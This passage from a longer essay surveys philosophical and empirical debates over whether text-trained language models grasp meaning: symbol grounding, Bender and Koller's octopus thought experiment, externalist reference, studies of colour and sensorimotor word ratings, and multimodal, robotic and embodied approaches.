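| Far more training text | Hard to tell in a finished model | Partly, since small models learn much of English grammar from 100 million words | No | Yes, in how it learns |
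| Learning impossible languages | Yes in GPT-2, though results conflict | Unknown, though a weaker memory might help | No | Probably, if children really can't learn them |
| No living tissue | No known effect on reasoning | Functionalists say yes, and Seth doubts it for consciousness | Not on present evidence | Not by itself |

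## Can a system without a body or senses mean what it says?

A language model can write that lemons are sour, though it has never tasted one. Critics hold that such a sentence means something only to the people who read it. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this worry the symbol grounding problem, where grounding is the connection between words and the things they are about. Someone who knows no Chinese would face the same problem if they had to learn it from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition would lead to more unfamiliar words, and eventually back to the first, without the person learning what any of them means.

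Someone who already knows enough words can learn new ones from definitions, as a person who knows what horses and stripes are can learn "zebra". *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which Harnad co-wrote, asks how large that starting vocabulary must be. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) adds that people probably learn those first words through their senses and movements. Harnad was writing about programs that manipulate symbols. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), he expected that combining them with neural networks could solve the problem. But he wanted the networks to connect symbols to sensory input, and a model trained only on text has none.

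### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the problem to language models with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A describes a catapult she has built for coconuts and asks for suggestions, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to write in similar exchanges. Then a bear chases A. She has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon, but the octopus has no idea what she means.

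Bender and Koller call the observable part of language, such as marks or sounds, its form. They define meaning as a relation between expressions (*E*) and the intents that people use them to convey (*I*):

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

One pair in this relation would be "Open the window!" and the wish that someone open a particular window. The argument runs:

1. Meaning links form to something outside language.
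2. Form alone doesn't contain enough information for anyone to learn that link.
3. A language model trains only on form.
4. So a language model can't learn meaning.

The dispute is mostly about the second premise. Bender and Koller support it by imagining a model trained on all the Java code shared on GitHub but never shown a program running. They say it would be ridiculous to expect the model to execute one. They concede, however, that the code includes tests stating what a program should return for a given input, so a learner able to interpret those tests could learn some of the meaning. Ordinary text similarly contains instructions followed by complaints that they didn't work, and descriptions of coconuts by people who have opened them. Bender and Koller also accept that models learn a "reflection" of meaning. The claim that form carries no information about meaning is therefore too strong,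 but text may still leave out something important.

The third premise doesn't quite fit today's assistants. Developers also train them on human ratings, and Bender and Koller count records of whether a conversation succeeded as a possible source of grounding. A model can learn from ratings which replies people wanted, but not what an object such as a coconut looks like.

Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would eventually give itself away. When they described the bear to GPT-2, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give usable advice about bears and catapults, and LLaMa-3.1-405B, which takes only text, won more than half its games in San Diego. So a system can learn from text to handle requests it has never seen. It still couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects, and whether that failure matters depends on what meaning is, which researchers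 disagree about. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which about half of the specialists in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

### Meaning as a place in a network

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, deny that words get their meaning mainly from the objects they pick out. "Perpetual motion machine" means something although no such machine can exist. The objects don't settle what "postage stamp" means either. People would recognize a stamp made of clear glass, or one larger than a house, even if they had never considered that such stamps were possible, because they know that a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered. On this view, a concept's meaning is its role among other concepts, which for a stamp include payment, letters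 and delivery.

A text-trained model can learn many of these relations, since people's concepts shaped the text. Piantadosi and Hill don't claim that it learns them all. The octopus's concept of a coconut doesn't include what coconuts look like, but they compare this to not knowing that water is H₂O. People meant something by "water" before they knew its chemical composition, and learning it added to what they meant.

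If a concept is a role, a model has the concept only to the extent that its internal states stand in the right relations and affect what it does. Meaning is then a matter of degree and can be tested. In the Texas experiment, replacing Texas with California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku changed the capital it named, which is some evidence that its internal states play such a role. GPT-4o's rhyme suggests a gap, since a model that can define a rhyme scheme but can't complete one has only part of the role. Neither result requires the model to have seen anything. But the theory has trouble explaining why a network of relations is about stamps rather than other things related in the same way.

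### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, look for the answer outside the network. In their example, ants crossing some sand happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student called Luke sends a friend the same sentence. Gödel proved this, so Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, while the ants have said nothing. Luke can do this even though all he knows about Peano comes from one false sentence he read.

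When Luke says "Peano," he refers to Peano because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. On this view, called externalism, what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Similarly, many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but they can still say something false if they point at an elm and call it a beech. They rely on experts to say which trees are which.

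A model trained on the sentence that Luke read got the name "Peano" from the same community he did. If that is enough for Luke to refer to Peano, the model's lack of contact with Peano doesn't stop its word from referring to him too. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to the community in the required sense, which may take at least an implicit intention to use words as others do. They also warn against demanding more of models than of small children.

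Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, gives a reason to think that reference requires an intention to refer. The word "gold" has causal links to jewellers' shops and chemistry textbooks as well as to the metal. Following Hilary Putnam's later work, Müller argues that the word picks out the metal because the speaker wants to refer to it. Mandelkern and Linzen's last example suggests otherwise. Izzy has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth, with a screen of text as his only contact with the world. When he learns to write about Peano, most people would accept that he refers to Peano. But Izzy also writes "Get me out of here!" and has a human brain, so readers probably assume that he wants things.

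Inherited reference answers the octopus argument, but it makes reference too easy to achieve to be much evidence about cognition. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that even n-gram models, which choose each word from counts of short sequences, produce meaningful text. The words in a printed book can also refer to lemons, but nobody thinks the book means anything by them. A model that invents a name for something nobody has named before is a more revealing case, because the name has no earlier use from which to inherit its reference.

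### Structure shared by text and the world

People judge orange to lie between red and yellow. Sighted writers leave traces of such judgements in what they write about sunsets, fruit and paint. Piantadosi and Hill cite work by Abdou and colleagues in which a model trained only on text recovered key parts of how people arrange colours. This result is direct evidence against the idea that text contains nothing about what words stand for.

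Knowing how colours are arranged relative to one another isn't enough to tell which colour is which. Suppose 12 hues were evenly spaced around a circle. Someone could turn the circle to any of 12 positions and could also flip it over, giving 24 ways to match names to hues with every distance correct. Identifying one hue would leave two ways, and identifying a second would leave one, unless it was directly opposite the first. Real colours are arranged less symmetrically, so there are fewer possible matches to rule out. It is therefore unsurprising that, as Patel and Pavlick found, language models could match their own arrangement to the real one from a few examples.

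Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, argues that text alone can never remove this ambiguity. He assumes, for simplicity, that a language pairs each concept with exactly one word and that a model learns only how likely each word is in each context. He then imagines a second community, perhaps of intelligent ants, whose world has no concepts in common with ours but who, by coincidence, use the same words with the same probabilities. A model trained on our text would be identical to one trained on theirs, so nothing inside it could determine whether a word had our meaning or the ants'.

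Such a coincidence is possible, but a small calculation suggests how unlikely it is. Take 20 concepts in each world, and suppose that any two concepts in a world have an even chance of being related. There are 190 pairs and 20! ways to match one world's concepts to the other's, so the chance that any match preserves all the relations is less than

$$\frac{20!}{2^{190}} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{-39}$$

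Real concepts aren't related at random, but real vocabularies are also far larger than 20 words. Piantadosi and Hill mention a practical sign that the relations are distinctive. Researchers have aligned the word vectors of two languages well enough to translate between them without being told which words correspond. (Bender and Koller conceded that highly accurate translation of this kind would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless translation doesn't require understanding.)

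Nissani's argument requires only that the coincidence be possible, however improbable. But the same objection applies to people, since a brain receives only nerve signals, and a very different world could in principle produce the same ones. Externalists would add that the model's text came from our world and not from the ants', whether or not anything inside the model records this. The argument shows that the patterns in text don't logically guarantee what the words are about, but it doesn't show that a model has no understanding.

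### What text leaves out

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, measured how much of people's knowledge about words a model can recover. They used existing ratings of about 4,442 words on 18 dimensions, from 829 people in one collection and 3,500 in another. Seven dimensions, such as how exciting a word is, don't concern a particular sense or movement. Six concern the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five concern movements of body parts, such as the torso. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini each rated the same words four times under matching instructions.

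The researchers compared each model's ratings with individual people's ratings, and people's ratings with each other's. The table shows the number of dimensions on which they found no evidence that a model's ratings were less similar to a person's than another person's ratings were.

| Model | Other dimensions (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
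| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers also compared how the words relate to each other. For example, pasta and roses both smell, but pasta is more like noodles than roses once you include taste and appearance. By this measure, the OpenAI models matched people almost as well on the senses as on the other dimensions, but much less well on movement. The Google models did about equally badly on both.

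These four models are old, and a rating task tests whether a model can estimate what people experience, not whether it experiences anything. The results still fit the weaker version of the octopus argument. People write a lot about whether things are exciting or pleasant, and much less about how they use their torsos. GPT-4's lead over the others also shows that one model's low score doesn't establish a limit on what models can learn from text.

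People who are blind from birth provide another test, because they learn about colour largely from what others say. In 2021, Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues found that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to answer "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana. But both groups judged that two bananas are more likely to match in colour than two cars, gave similar explanations, and reasoned alike about invented objects. So conversation can convey how colour works better than it conveys particular facts about colours. Blind people still have bodies and other senses, as Xu and colleagues point out, so these findings show only that a rich concept of colour doesn't require sight.

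Segersven and Ilkka Arminen looked for this kind of gap in live conversation with a test among rock climbers, which they ran in 2025. According to Segersven and Henttonen, the model was fluent in climbing slang and knew the facts, but it couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. This could be because it had no body, or because it had never belonged to a group of climbers. People, who do have bodies, fail such tests too. Segersven and Henttonen note that second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns. The right comparison for the model would be someone who had read every book about climbing but had never climbed. The difference may also depend on the subject and the model, since judges in the Finnish test who relied on physical surroundings did no better than chance.

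### Adding pictures, sound and movement

Many models now also train on images and sound. A model that has learned from captioned photographs can pick out the coconut, which removes the octopus's most obvious limitation. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn meaning from additional data, to the extent that the data reflect what speakers intend. One of their tests of meaning was to answer a question such as how many dogs in a photograph are jumping, and they expected a system to fail only if it had never seen text and pictures connected.

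In Xu and colleagues' study, the models with visual training, GPT-4 and Gemini, resembled people more on dimensions related to vision, and the benefit seemed to extend to touch. GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than its access to images, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of visual training. Images also don't supply smell or the effort of lifting something, and Gemini still has zeros in the table for the senses and movement despite its visual training.

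Studies of children suggest that recorded pictures and sound may also be a poor substitute for interacting with people. Bender and Koller cite a report that Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and an experiment in which babies learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds when a speaker visited them but not when they watched one on video. Toddlers learn a new word when they and the speaker are attending to the same object, but not when the speaker is hidden behind a screen. A model may still manage without the help children need, as it does with grammar.

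Robot data add actions and their results. In 2023, Google DeepMind trained a model called RT-2 on text and pictures from the web, together with records of a robot arm performing tasks. Short strings of numbers stood for the arm's movements, so the model could produce a movement the same way it produced a word. Such a system connects "pick up the rock" with a rock, a movement and a changed scene. That is much closer to what Harnad wanted, and it supplies parts of a concept's role that Piantadosi and Hill thought models lacked, such as how one's own behaviour affects the surroundings.

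None of this answers Searle's response to the robot reply. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) summarizes that response as the claim that cameras and microphones supply "just more Chinese". But someone who thinks meaning depends on roles or causal links has good reason to consider a model with a camera and an arm better grounded than one that has encountered rocks only in text.

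### A body with needs

Some philosophers and neuroscientists think that sensors and motors would still leave out what matters most. Francisco Varela and Evan Thompson argued that minds grow out of the effort of living things to stay alive. A bacterium swims towards sugar, and sugar is food only because the bacterium needs it. Antonio Damasio similarly traces feelings to the regulation of the body. Applied to language models, the argument runs:

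1. Nothing can mean anything to a system unless things can go well or badly for it.
2. Things can go well or badly only for a system that has to act to keep itself going.
3. A language model doesn't have to do anything to keep itself going.
4. So nothing means anything to a language model.

The third premise is true of an ordinary chat model, which runs or stops as its operator chooses. The second premise is hard to state correctly. A robot vacuum cleaner acts to keep itself going when it returns to its charger, but few people would say that a flat battery is bad for it. A defender of the premise can require that the system also build and repair itself, as a cell does, but that comes close to requiring life. The premise then needs the same kind of defence as the claim that thought requires living tissue.

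The first premise conflates two senses of "mean", representing something as being so and caring about it. It is hard to see what hunger contributes to understanding that 7 is a prime number, and nobody has shown that the steps Llama-3.1-8B uses to find the month six months after August would work better in a system that could starve. The premise is much more plausible for "afraid" or "exhausted", and those were the subjects on which the climbing model was unconvincing. It is also plausible for promises and apologies. Someone who says "I promise to pay you back" normally has something to lose by breaking her word, but a model that writes the same sentence may represent repayment well without having anything to lose.

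Kingson Man and Damasio proposed in 2019 that engineers build robots from soft, easily damaged materials, so that the robots would have to look after themselves. If two such robots had the same language training but only one had to protect its body, researchers could check whether that robot talked about danger more like a person. A difference would show that needs affect how a system uses words, though someone who thinks meaning requires caring might say that the robot still didn't care what happened to it.
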